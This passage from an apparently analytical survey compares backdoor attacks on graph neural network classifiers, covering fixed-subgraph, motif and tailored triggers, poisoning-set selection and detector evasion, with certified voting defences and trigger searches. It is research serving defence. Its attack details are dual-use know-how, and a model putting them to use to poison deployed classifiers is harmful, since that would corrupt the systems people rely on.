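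*GRAFT* replaces the chain with multiplexers, which choose between inputs, and makes those inputs identical so that the choice has no effect. The attack hid Trojans 98% to 100% of the time on test sets of the same sizes, and the altered training circuits worked as before on 100,000 test inputs. The researchers argue that multiplexers look more like ordinary logic than a long chain of inversions does, but they do not support this with a detection test. A choice between identical inputs is redundant, so optimisation would probably remove this trigger as well.

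### Apps that still run

Programs seem easier to alter than molecules. Xi and colleagues tested GTA's tailored triggers on a GNN that detects Android malware from call graphs, whose nodes are functions and whose edges are calls between them. In one version of the test, they edited the graph freely. In the other, the changes had to be possible in the app itself, leave its original functions intact and, where possible, cause no observable change in its behaviour. Success rates are in percent and accuracy drops in percentage points.

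| Information the attack uses | Success, free edits | Success, working app | Accuracy drop, free edits | Accuracy drop, working app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 97.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Edges and features | 100 | 96.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The collection contains only about 200 apps. All the percentages match whole numbers out of 106, so the requirement to keep the app working probably reduced the attacker's successes by three in the first row and four in the second. Those differences could be due to chance. The requirement also added one error on clean apps in each case.

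The clean models' accuracies, 95.3% and 98.1%, are consistent with testing on the same 106 apps, so the success rates probably include apps that were already in the target class. If half of the apps were in that class and kept their label, a success rate of 94.3% would mean that the attack changed the label of 47 of the other 53, or about 89%. Even then, the need to keep the program working did not hinder the attack much.

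Xi and colleagues report this comparison only for tailored triggers. A fixed subgraph could also suit software if the attacker attaches it to the program's existing graph, because the attacker can add the same inactive code to many programs. Replacing part of the graph would be much harder, since that could delete calls the program needs.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The circuit and Android experiments show that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor while keeping the object working. But the models attacked were research models trained on small public collections, so the experiments don't show how often this would succeed against a deployed system, which might have far more training data, simplify its inputs first, or combine the GNN's output with other checks.

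As of October 2026, there seems to be no public record of an attack of this kind on a deployed graph classifier. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because victims may never notice a backdoor, or may not disclose it if they do.

The closest account from outside research is *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline*, by the security company Mitiga. It describes an attack on a customer in which a tampered file reached cloud storage and set off a scheduled training run. The file contained inconsistent labels and a trigger, and the attacker could later use special inputs to make the deployed model misbehave. The account does not describe a graph classifier, and outsiders cannot verify it because Mitiga anonymised and generalised some details to protect the customer. If it is accurate, someone has already carried out the training stage of a backdoor attack on a real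 company, apparently by exploiting ordinary web vulnerabilities rather than by contributing data as a user.

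## Fixed and other triggers tested side by side

At least four teams have used a fixed random subgraph to attack a GCN trained on PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 proteins labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes. The success rate was 33% in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, 52% in *Motif-Backdoor*, 73% in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and 98% in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. This last attacker had the highest success rate but poisoned the least data, 1% of the dataset (about 11 proteins), compared with about 83 proteins in *Motif-Backdoor*.

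All four teams meant to run the attack of Zhang and colleagues, yet their success rates on the same proteins varied by up to 65 percentage points. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks. Comparisons are more informative within a study that ran several attacks under the same conditions.

### Five comparisons and who ran them

A fifth comparison comes from *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the DPSBA attack. Like GTA, DPSBA generates a trigger for each graph, but it keeps the true labels and trains the generator to avoid detection.

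| Study | Datasets | Models | Trigger budget | Poisoned training graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif-Backdoor* | PROTEINS, AIDS, NCI1, DBLP_v1 | GCN, SAGPool, GIN | At most 4 nodes | 10% |
| *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* | PROTEINS, FRANKENSTEIN, Fingerprint, Windows programs | GCN, GAT, GIN, GraphSAGE | 5 nodes (5 edge changes for TRAP) | 6.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | PROTEINS, AIDS, Fingerprint | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 20% of nodes for ABARC | About 1% |
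| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | PROTEINS, NCI1, Mutagenicity, ENZYMES | GCN, GIN | Each rival's original settings | 10% |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | PROTEINS, AIDS, FRANKENSTEIN, ENZYMES | GCN, GIN, SAGPool | 4 nodes | 5% |

In all five comparisons, a team proposing a new attack ran the fixed subgraph as a baseline, so it had little reason to tune it. Three of the teams also gave the fixed subgraph four or five nodes regardless of graph size. The original rule of 20% would give four nodes for AIDS molecules, but 157 instead of five for the Windows programs, which average 782 nodes.

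GTA was also at a disadvantage in *Motif-Backdoor* and *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, because it could only poison the training data instead of altering a pre-trained model.

The next table shows each study's published results, averaged over every combination of dataset and model. The first number is the success rate in percent, and the number in brackets is the clean accuracy drop in percentage points.

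| Study | Fixed random subgraph | Fixed motif | GTA | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif-Backdoor* | 56.3 (3.2) | 76.8 (3.5) at random positions, 84.6 (2.6) at chosen ones | 76.4 (3.0) | |
| *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* | 50.4 (2.4) | | 57.1 (4.7) | TRAP 74.8 (1.2) |
| Dong and colleagues | 97.6 (0.4) | | 98.9 (0.6) | ABARC 98.6 (0.1) |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 68.5 (0.4) | 85.7 (2.8) | 86.7 (2.1) | TRAP 79.0 (2.5), similarity edits 93.7 (4.2) |
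| Wang, Sun and colleagues | 61.3 (4.2) | 67.6 (4.6) | 92.5 (3.7) | DPSBA 95.0 (2.3) |

GTA beat the random subgraph in every study, by an average of 1 to 31 points. A motif trigger is also a single fixed subgraph, but it did about as well as GTA in two of the three studies that included one. In *Motif-Backdoor*, the motif at random positions beat GTA in four of the 12 combinations, lost in seven and tied in one. In the experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the motif beat TRAP in all eight combinations, even though TRAP chooses its edge changes separately for each graph. Most of the random subgraph's deficit in these two studies therefore seems to come from drawing the pattern at random rather than from using the same pattern in every graph.

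The five studies are not fully independent. At least nine success rates in *Stealthy Yet Effective* match those in *Motif-Backdoor* to two decimals, even though the two studies used different data splits and poisoning rates. In four of the nine, the matching figures are for different attacks, one that puts the trigger on the most important nodes and one that puts it on the least important. *Stealthy Yet Effective* probably reuses some of *Motif-Backdoor*'s results, so its PROTEINS figures in particular don't count as a replication.

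Small test sets make the comparison still less certain. Dong and colleagues inserted triggers into only 56 to 100 graphs per dataset, so 98% and 99% on AIDS differ by one molecule. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, the rates for Windows programs match whole numbers of programs out of 55 for the fixed subgraph and 54 for TRAP, while GTA's rates fit several smaller totals, such as 34 and 39. The attacks were apparently not tested on the same set of graphs, and each rate seems to come from one run.

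The main results of all five also lack a control that Zhang and colleagues used, which was to test the trigger on a clean classifier. This omission matters most on ENZYMES, where the clean GCN of Wang, Zhang and colleagues was only 36% accurate.

### Edge edits that resemble data augmentation

Data augmentation adds slightly altered copies of training examples so that a model learns to ignore small differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of a trigger made from this kind of edit. They argue that such triggers attract less attention than an inserted subgraph because augmentation is routine.

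The first compares the features of each pair of nodes. It adds up to two edges between the most similar unconnected nodes and deletes up to two between the least similar connected ones. With one edit of each kind in propanol (C–C–C–O), it would delete the carbon–oxygen bond and join the first carbon to the third.

The second only deletes edges, and prefers those whose endpoints have few neighbours. The probability of deleting an edge is

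$$p = 0.8 \times \frac{s_{\max}-s}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

where *s* is the logarithm of the average degree centrality of the edge's two endpoints, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all edges in the graph. In propanol, the middle bond joins two atoms of degree 2, so it has the highest *s* and always survives. Each outer bond has the lowest *s* and disappears with probability 0.8. The molecule loses 1.6 of its three bonds on average, and 64% of the time both end atoms come loose. This is a much larger change than the word "augmentation" suggests.

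The third version sets 15% of the features to zero in the 30% of nodes with the lowest degree, choosing the features the model relies on least. It leaves the edges unchanged.

The attacker also chooses which graphs to poison. They train a surrogate GCN on the poisoned data and count forgetting events, in which the model gives a poisoned graph the target label after one pass through the data but not after the next. A graph that the model keeps forgetting is hard to fit, so it presumably has more influence on what the model learns. The attacker replaces the least-forgotten graphs with random new ones, retrains, and repeats this for 40 rounds. The share replaced starts at half and then depends on how the success rate changes. At the end, the attacker keeps the set with the highest success rate.

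The three versions averaged 93.7%, 92.3% and 88.7%, all above GTA and the fixed motif, but the other attacks poisoned randomly selected graphs. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues also selected graphs at random for the similarity edits, the average fell to 86.1%, about the same as GTA's 86.7% and the motif's 85.7%. The lead over those two attacks therefore came from the choice of graphs to poison. The lead over the random subgraph mostly remained, at about 18 points.

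Random edge changes on carefully selected graphs succeeded 68.8% of the time, almost the same as the fixed random subgraph on randomly selected graphs (68.5%). The selection method doesn't depend on the kind of trigger and might well raise the fixed subgraph's success rate, but nobody seems to have combined the two. Like SBAG, the selection method requires an attacker who can read the whole training set and relabel any graph in it.

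The success rates against GCN and GIN in these results are oddly similar, differing by at most 1.7 points except for two attacks on ENZYMES. In *Motif-Backdoor*, by contrast, the random subgraph on AIDS succeeded 49% of the time against a GCN and 95% against a GIN. Testing both models in the later study may therefore provide little more evidence than testing one.

### When a fixed subgraph keeps up

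A fixed subgraph can nearly match a tailored trigger when the task is easy enough for both. *Motif-Backdoor* reports 94.5% for the random subgraph and 98.5% for GTA with a GIN on AIDS, where tailoring had little room to improve the result. When the random subgraph does much worse than this, an attacker can often close much of the gap by choosing a better fixed subgraph.

The fixed subgraph can also outperform GTA when the company trains its own model. On the Windows programs in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, it did so on three of the four models, with 49% against 12% for GCN, 60% against 31% for GIN and 58% against 16% for GraphSAGE. The attacker had used a GCN to generate GTA's triggers, so mismatched architectures can't explain the GCN result. More likely, GTA fits its triggers to one trained model, while the company's new model has to learn from scratch whatever those triggers have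 in common. Five identical nodes may be easier to learn than five nodes whose pattern changes each time.

The same study then made the layers of the attacked models twice as wide as the surrogate's. GTA's average success fell from 57% to 45%, and the fixed subgraph's fell from 50% to 40%. The fixed subgraph uses no surrogate, so the wider models may have been harder to attack with either trigger, and GTA's drop may not be a failure to transfer. TRAP's success barely changed, from 75% to 73%. TRAP also made fewer edits than the fixed subgraph. On FRANKENSTEIN molecules, it changes five node pairs, while a five-node fixed subgraph of density 0.8 changes about seven on average.

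GTA has an advantage when graphs have node features, because it can rewrite them. On FRANKENSTEIN, where Wang, Sun and colleagues found that even small feature changes had a large effect, GTA succeeded 99% of the time against a GCN, compared with 64% for the random subgraph. When Dong and colleagues restricted GTA to changing edges, its success rate averaged 72% over three datasets, while the fixed subgraph averaged 97.6%. This is the only direct comparison of fixed and GTA-generated edges without new features. However, they argue that changing edges alone may not be enough for a high success rate, which is hard to reconcile with their result for the fixed subgraph.

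The number of poisoned graphs also seems to matter. Wang, Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% of the ENZYMES training set, which was only 15 graphs. The random subgraph succeeded 26% to 38% of the time and the rare motif 16% to 22%, while GTA reached at least 95%. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues poisoned about 45 ENZYMES graphs, the motif succeeded 73% of the time against a GCN and the random subgraph 53%. The extra poisoned graphs probably helped the fixed triggers, but the two studies must also differ in other ways, because GTA did worse in the second, at 69%.

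The fixed random subgraph falls furthest behind when the poisoned graphs keep their true labels. In tests by Wang, Sun and colleagues on the AIDS dataset, its success rate dropped from 85.4% with false labels to 37.1% with true ones, while GTA's only dropped from 93.2% to 91.9%. A rare motif kept most of its effect (92.7% to 84.4%), but the most common motif in the data fell from 56.1% to 1.8%. Clean classifiers mislabel 1% to 2% of AIDS molecules anyway, so the common motif had almost no effect. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and two of the same co-authors, attributes the general weakness of clean-label attacks to competition from the natural patterns of the target class. A rare motif has less competition, and GTA can optimise its triggers to stand out from those patterns.

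### Five meanings of stealth

All five teams call their own attacks stealthy or evasive, but they use these words for several different properties.

| Property | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| Small loss of clean accuracy | All five studies |
| Small change to the graph | Wang, Sun and colleagues, indirectly, with an anomaly detector; *Motif-Backdoor* only shows pictures |
| No repeated pattern across graphs | None |
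| Plausible labels | Wang, Sun and colleagues, by comparing false and true labels |
| No need to edit the test graph | None |

A fixed subgraph has no consistent disadvantage in clean accuracy, which it reduced less than GTA did in three of the studies and slightly more in the other two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker attacks also reduce clean accuracy less, which would make a small drop a poor sign of stealth. Their own edge-deletion trigger is a counterexample, with a success rate of 92.3% and a drop of 0.5 points.

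For the second property, several teams limit the size of the changes their own attacks make but don't measure the changes made by competing attacks. Wang, Sun and colleagues instead used a detector called SIGNET, which scores how unusual each graph looks. They report the AUC, the probability that a random graph with a trigger scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% means the detector does no better than guessing.

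The average AUC was 78.6% for the fixed random subgraph and 85.4% for GTA. GTA's triggers were easier to detect in 11 of the 12 combinations, so adapting a trigger to each graph did not make the graphs look more normal. The individual figures are noisy, though. On FRANKENSTEIN, the AUC for the random subgraph ranged from 65% to 86% across the attacked classifiers. Drawing the subgraph doesn't involve the classifier, so these differences should come only from chance, in the draw or in the detector's training.

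DPSBA did look more normal, with an average AUC of 64.6%, because its generator trains against two networks meant to distinguish altered graphs from clean ones. This also makes the attack succeed less often. Against a GCN on PROTEINS, DPSBA succeeded 73.9% of the time with an AUC of 60.1%. Without the two networks, it succeeded 90.9% of the time, but the AUC rose to 90.2%.

None of these studies searched for patterns that repeat across graphs, and SIGNET scores each graph separately. Such a search might also expose the edge-deletion trigger, although that trigger has no fixed shape. If the trigger often cuts off the end atoms of molecules, as in propanol, a defender could look for molecules with disconnected single atoms.

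Plausible labels matter most to a defender who checks the data by hand. Every attack except DPSBA used false labels in the main comparisons, so the fixed subgraph was no worse than the others in this respect. Wang, Sun and colleagues also argue that false labels make poisoned graphs look anomalous, because the detector's AUC for the random subgraph on AIDS fell from 98% to 61% when the labels were true. But their definition of stealth applies the detector to the graph without its label. If the experiment did the same, a false label could not have raised the score directly. Keeping the true labels also means poisoning graphs from a different class, which could have caused the difference.

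Only a semantic trigger can work without edits to the test graph, and none of the five comparisons includes one. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe SBAG among earlier attacks but do not test it. The nearest comparison is Sun and Dai's experiment with clean-label poisoning, in which rare atom types outperformed fixed random subgraphs as triggers, but they still had to insert the atoms at test time. A full comparison would need molecules or other graphs with node types, and separate success rates for edited and unedited test graphs. The rate for unedited graphs could not be measured for a subgraph that never occurs naturally, because no unedited graph would contain it.

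## What a voting defence can guarantee

A detector such as SIGNET can miss triggers it hasn't been tested on. A certified defence comes with a proof that no trigger up to a certain size can change its answer for a given graph. Zhang and colleagues wanted such a proof because attackers often adapt to defences that lack one. They cite image-classifier backdoors that had already got past the best defences of the time.

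The defence classifies many random samples of a graph and takes a vote on the label. On an average Twitter graph, its guarantee covers triggers of at most three nodes, while the attack's default trigger has 13.

### Voting on samples of a graph

The method, randomized subsampling, comes from image recognition, where it blanks out most of the pixels. On a graph, the defence picks 10% of the node pairs at random, keeps any edges that join those pairs and deletes all other edges. It repeats this to make 100 samples, classifies each with the GNN and outputs the most common label.

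In an average Twitter graph, a sample covers 196 of the 1,953 node pairs. It keeps all 63 nodes but only about 103 of the roughly 1,021 edges, so the average degree falls from 32 to about 3.

A small trigger changes few pairs, so most samples include none of them. Those samples are the same as they would be for the clean graph, so the GNN gives them the same labels. This works only if the program recalculates node degrees for each sample. If it kept the full graph's degrees as features, the trigger would affect every sample.

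Other researchers had tried adding random noise to images instead. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which that method's certified accuracy fell to zero once the attacker could change three pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a defence provably classifies correctly even under attack.

### From votes to a trigger size

Let *s* be the number of node pairs in the graph and *z* the number in each sample. Let *p* with subscript *l* be the probability that the GNN gives the winning label *l* to a random sample of the clean graph. An attacker then changes *R* pairs. The share of possible samples that contain none of the changed pairs is

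$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

The bottom term counts all the ways to choose *z* pairs, and the top term counts those that avoid the *R* changed ones. The remaining share of samples, 1 − *q*, may get new labels. In the worst case, they all had label *l* before the attack and all have the same other label after it. Label *l* still wins if what remains is more than half:

$$p_l - (1-q) > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - p_l)\binom{s}{z}$$

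The defence doesn't know the true probability, only that *d* with subscript *l* of its *d* samples got label *l*. It therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a cautious estimate from below. The bound is the probability at which so many votes for *l*, or more, would occur only 0.1% of the time. In general it is a quantile of the Beta distribution:

$$\underline{p_l} = B(0.001;\; d_l,\; d-d_l+1)$$

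If all 100 samples get the same label, the true probability of that label is at least about 0.933, with 99.9% confidence. This bound is the value of *p* for which *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.001.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues convert the limit on pairs into a limit on nodes. A trigger with *T* nodes can change at most *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs, so the certified trigger size is the largest *T* for which the inequality holds when *R* = *T*(*T* − 1)/2.

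### At most three nodes

For an average Twitter graph with a unanimous vote, *q*, the fraction of samples that avoid all the changes, must exceed 1.5 − 0.933 = 0.567. It is 0.589 with five changed pairs and 0.530 with six, so the defence can certify up to five. A three-node trigger has three pairs and a four-node trigger has six, so the largest trigger it can certify has three nodes. The default trigger has 78 pairs, far more than the limit of five.

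Most votes are not unanimous, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the majority shrinks. A label wins with 51 of 100 votes, but it needs 76 to be certified against a two-node trigger and 90 against a three-node one.

Drawing more samples helps only slightly. About 230 unanimous votes would certify four nodes, but no number of votes could certify five, because fewer than half of all samples avoid all ten changed pairs. Ten unanimous votes are too few to certify anything, since their lower bound is only 0.501.

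The conversion to nodes is somewhat pessimistic. A trigger with the default density matches about half of the pairs it replaces in an average Twitter graph, so a four-node trigger would change all six pairs only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, it would change at most five, which the guarantee covers. The default trigger changes about 38 pairs, so it is still outside the guarantee.

Graph size hardly affects how large a trigger the defence can tolerate. Each changed pair has a 10% chance of being in a sample, so *q* is close to 0.9 to the power *R* unless the graph is tiny. The table assumes 100 unanimous votes and graphs of roughly average size for each dataset.

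| Graph | Nodes | Pairs | Changed pairs certified | Trigger nodes certified | Default trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 12 | 66 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Twitter | 63 | 1,953 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| COLLAB | 73 | 2,628 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Invented larger graph | 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 | 3 | 200 |

The attack sets its trigger size as a share of the average graph size, while the largest trigger size the defence can certify stays almost constant. The defence can therefore certify the default trigger on Bitcoin if the vote is nearly unanimous, but the trigger exceeds the certified size by more as graphs grow.

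To certify larger triggers, the defence has to keep fewer pairs. These figures are for the 63-node Twitter graph, again with 100 unanimous votes.

| Pairs kept | Edges left in an average sample | Changed pairs certified | Trigger nodes certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 (10%) | 103 | 5 | 3 |
| 98 (5%) | 51 | 11 | 5 |
| 40 (2%) | 21 | 27 | 7 |
| 20 (1%) | 10 | 54 | 10 |
| 13 (0.7%) | 7 | 83 | 13 |

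Certifying the default trigger would leave about seven edges among 63 people. The GNN would have to recognise a fake user from those seven edges almost every time. A GNN that gave every graph the same label would produce unanimous votes but be useless, so a certified size is only meaningful together with accuracy.

### The results on Twitter

In the experiments, every Twitter test graph had a certified trigger size below 10% of the average graph, or at most six nodes. The defence still worked well against the default trigger, reducing the attack's success rate by 0.39 and accuracy on clean graphs by only 0.02. When the trigger grew from 20% to 30% of the average graph, or from 13 to 19 nodes, the defence reduced the success rate by less than 0.01.

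Zhang and colleagues attribute the defence's failure at 30% to the small certified sizes. But the 13-node trigger used at 20% is also far above the certified size, so this doesn't explain why the defence worked there. Nearly every sample contains some part of the trigger in both cases, since in an average graph only about 2% of samples avoid all the changes that a 13-node trigger makes, and about 0.01% avoid those of a 19-node trigger.

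The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single changed pair is enough to flip a sample's vote. A real GNN may need more than that. An average sample contains about six edges of the 13-node trigger, scattered among 13 nodes, and about 14 edges of the 19-node trigger. The GNN may often fail to recognise the smaller trigger from six edges but recognise the larger one from 14. Voting would also amplify the difference, because a trigger that sways 45% of the samples fails and one that sways 55% succeeds. This explanation is untested, and an attacker who knows about the defence could choose the larger trigger.

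Beyond ten samples, adding more made almost no difference to the attack success rate, although the number of samples matters for the certificate. Keeping a larger share of the pairs improved accuracy but also let more attacks succeed.

The defence also depends on how the company trains its GNN. A GNN trained only on whole graphs, where the average node has 32 neighbours, has to classify samples where the average node has three. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the GNN on samples, drawing a new one each time the training program used a graph. The table shows the results of the vote on Twitter with and without this change.

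| Training graphs | Accuracy, clean GNN | Accuracy, backdoored GNN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Subsampled | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Without the change, the classifier does no better than chance. The trigger probably contributes little to the 0.97 success rate, since a GNN that can't classify the samples accurately may label nearly everyone genuine.

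The success rate of 0.35 doesn't match the reported reduction of 0.39, which would lower the original 0.82 to 0.43. The difference is about 20 of the 245 fake users, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. Even 0.43 would be a large improvement, but the defence can't be expected to reduce the rate to zero, because the undefended backdoored classifier passed 28% of fake users without any trigger.

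Subsampled training also samples the poisoned graphs, so the GNN can learn to associate remnants of the trigger with the target label. A larger trigger leaves more to learn from. Training on complete graphs would keep the GNN from learning to associate remnants with the label, but would make the defence too inaccurate to use.

### Poisoned training data

The guarantee applies to any GNN, including a backdoored one, but covers only changes to the test graph. It concerns whether inserting a trigger into a clean graph changes the predicted label. If poisoning has led the GNN to misclassify the clean graph, the defence may certify the wrong label.

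This happens to some extent in practice. After poisoned training alone, the classifier labelled more fake Twitter users as genuine. A certificate for one of these additional users would guarantee that inserting a small trigger does not change this incorrect label.

The proof concerns the label that the GNN gives to a majority of all possible samples, but the actual vote uses only some of them. If an attack reduces that label's share to 51%, a vote on 100 samples can still choose a different label by chance.

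### Smoothing against tailored triggers

Xi and colleagues tested a related defence against GTA that samples nodes instead of pairs. They used the public ChEMBL model, with Toxicant as the victim's task. At a sampling ratio of 0.8, the defence removes a random 20% of the atoms and sets a random 20% of the remaining atoms' features to zero. Like Khan and colleagues in their noise test on BadImplant, they measured success rates but did not derive a guarantee.

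Lower ratios made the attack less successful but also reduced clean accuracy more. Xi and colleagues concluded that the defence may not be practical.

GTA's default trigger has only three nodes, but these make up a large part of a molecule. If the defence removes four of the 19 atoms in an average Toxicant molecule, all three trigger atoms remain in about 47% of samples. The defence would have to keep no more than three atoms for most samples to contain none of the trigger, and three atoms are probably too few to judge whether a molecule is toxic.

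The experiment may overstate the loss of accuracy. Xi and colleagues used subsampling only to inspect test graphs and apparently did not train the GNN on subsampled graphs, a step that made a large difference on Twitter. They also report no results for their universal triggers under this defence, so it is unclear whether tailoring a trigger makes it harder to outvote.

### Dividing the graph instead of sampling it

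*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) gives another early certificate that works for any GNN. Its method classifies noisy copies of the graph, in which each pair of nodes has a set probability of losing its edge or, if it has none, gaining one. This suits sparse graphs poorly. If the probability is 30%, a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds keeps about 21 of its bonds and gains about 120 false ones.

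*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function, which always turns the same text into the same number, assigns each pair of nodes to one of 30 groups based on the nodes' IDs. Each group's edges form one piece of the graph, and each piece keeps all the nodes and their features. The GNN classifies each piece, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

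Every edge belongs to exactly one piece, so an attacker who adds or deletes an edge can change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the winner's lead by two. A vote of 30 to 0 therefore survives 14 changed edges, or 15 if the rule for ties favours the original label. This is enough to cover any trigger of five nodes, or six if ties favour the original label. The published formula allows 15 edges in either case, which seems to overlook ties that go the other way. The guarantee holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence, because the defence uses no randomness.

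Xia and colleagues compared GNNCert with subsampling on eight datasets, and GNNCert had higher certified accuracy in most cases. Subsampling used 1,000 random samples of 10%. They explain that a changed edge can affect only one of GNNCert's pieces but many random samples. This is true, but the affected shares of the votes differ less than the counts do, because one piece in 30 is 3.3% of the votes and a changed pair appears in 10% of the samples. The table compares the methods on the 63-node Twitter graph, assuming unanimous votes.

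| Method | Predictions per graph | Edges in each | Changed pairs certified | Trigger nodes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, 10% of pairs | 1,000 | 103 | 6 | 4 |
| Subsampling, 3.4% of pairs | 1,000 | 35 | 19 | 6 |
| GNNCert, 30 groups | 30 | 34 | 14 or 15 | 5 or 6 |

Subsampling could certify slightly more changes than GNNCert if its samples were as sparse as GNNCert's pieces. Much of GNNCert's advantage may therefore come from using smaller pieces. But GNNCert needs far fewer predictions. It took 8 seconds to classify the test molecules in MUTAG, while subsampling took 25.

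Using more groups raises the limit but leaves less of the graph in each group. To cover all 78 pairs of the default Twitter trigger, GNNCert would need about 157 groups with six or seven edges each. Subsampling covers a trigger of the same size with about seven edges per sample, so dividing the graph does not avoid this trade-off.

GNNCert can also cover changed features, which matters for triggers like GTA's. It divides the nodes' features, like the edges, into 30 groups and classifies all 900 combinations of an edge group and a feature group. If the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers any trigger that rewrites the edges and features of up to five nodes, including GTA's default three-node trigger.

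Attached triggers are harder to cover, because their new nodes would appear in every piece and could change every vote. Xia and colleagues suggest assigning each node to a single piece instead. On MUTAG, this gave a certified accuracy of 59% against an attacker who can add or delete one node and choose its edges freely. That result does not cover BadImplant's default triggers, which add dozens of nodes.

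### Certificates for shared and poisoned training

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own graphs, and a server averages the copies. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on this process and a defence. The attack learns where to put each trigger and what shape to give it. With four-node triggers and a fifth of the participants malicious, it succeeded 78% to 99% of the time on six datasets, compared with 33% to 57% for one fixed complete subgraph placed at random positions.

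The defence divides each test graph into pieces that share no nodes or edges and takes a vote. It certifies clean graphs against any trigger that changes up to 20 nodes and edges in total. Certified accuracy at this size was close to normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. If each changed edge and each node with changed features counts as one change, this limit covers a replacement trigger of up to six nodes, or five if it also changes their features.

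Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero on all six datasets and conclude that the defence fully stops their attack. The test graphs contained triggers from this attack, which are small enough for the general guarantee to cover, so the result doesn't show that the defence would stop a 13-node trigger.

In *AGNNCert* (2025), Li and Wang extended deterministic certificates to arbitrary combinations of changed edges, nodes and features, for both node and graph classification. They describe earlier certified defences as special cases of their own.

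A backdoor attack also poisons the training data, and only a certificate for that data addresses this half of the attack. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) provides one for changes to the edges, nodes and features of training graphs. It reports that its defence tolerates up to 25 changed edges or nodes in node classification and 30 in graph classification, but also that the tolerance is higher in node classification, so the two figures may be swapped. The defence reduces accuracy somewhat, for example from 0.73 to 0.68 for a GCN on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers.

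Even a limit of 30 changes is small compared with the original attack. On Twitter, poisoning a single average graph would exceed it. On Bitcoin, the attack changes about 40 pairs across all 22 poisoned graphs, which is much closer to the limit, but it also gives about 11 of those graphs false labels. A guarantee against the whole attack would have to cover the changed edges and false labels in training as well as the trigger in the test graph.

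## Finding the trigger in data or in the model

Voting defences certify robustness only against very small triggers, but a defender can also look for the trigger itself. An attacker who uses a fixed subgraph leaves the same pattern in every poisoned graph, which should make the trigger easier to find.

### Searching for dense subgraphs

Because the default trigger has a density of 0.8, Zhang and colleagues ran a program that looks for a dense group of nodes in each graph with a trigger. They gave it the exact trigger size, which a real defender would not know. They also tested deleting the edges of whatever the program found.

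| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs in which the search found the trigger | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Attack success rate before deletion | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Attack success rate after deletion | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on clean graphs after deletion | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The deletions hurt the classifier much more than the attack. Accuracy had been between 0.67 and 0.75, and on Bitcoin it fell almost to the level of guessing.

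The search fails because the trigger is denser than an average part of the graph, but not denser than the densest part. A 13-node trigger on Twitter has about 62 of its 78 possible edges. If 13 of a user's contacts are colleagues who all follow one another, they have all 78, and the program will pick them instead. The defender then deletes 78 genuine edges and leaves the trigger in place. On Bitcoin, an average clean graph already has at least 12 triangles. A program that picks a triangle at random would therefore find a triangular trigger at most once in 13 graphs, or 8% of the time, which is not far from the reported 13%.

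This search needs neither clean data nor access to the model, but it returns a dense group for every graph, including clean ones. An attacker can also evade it completely by using a trigger sparser than the surrounding graph, because such triggers still work.

### Searching for repetition

A dense-subgraph search examines one graph at a time, so it does not use the trigger's repetition across graphs. A defender could instead compare the training graphs and look for a subgraph that many graphs with the same label share. This is easy in sparse data if the trigger is a pattern that clean graphs lack, such as a triangle in the NCI1 molecules.

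Finding the trigger is much harder on Twitter. A graph of 63 nodes contains about 10¹³ groups of 13 nodes, and only one of them carries the trigger. Even a perfect search might not help, because clean Twitter graphs may contain the same trigger by chance. The attacker can also avoid repeating the trigger by drawing a new subgraph for every graph, and loses almost nothing by doing so.

One recent defence probably exploits repetition, though only in node classification. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* hides a node's features and trains a network to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger patterns are easy to memorise, so an unusually accurate reconstruction is a warning sign. The defence also hides each node from the classifier and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. It reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62 percentage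 points.

The study excludes graph-level defences from its comparison because they are designed to detect poisoned graphs rather than poisoned nodes. Its own method would need adapting for graph classification, where individual nodes have no predictions. A defender would instead have to measure how hiding a node affects the predicted label of the whole graph.

### Finding what a prediction depends on

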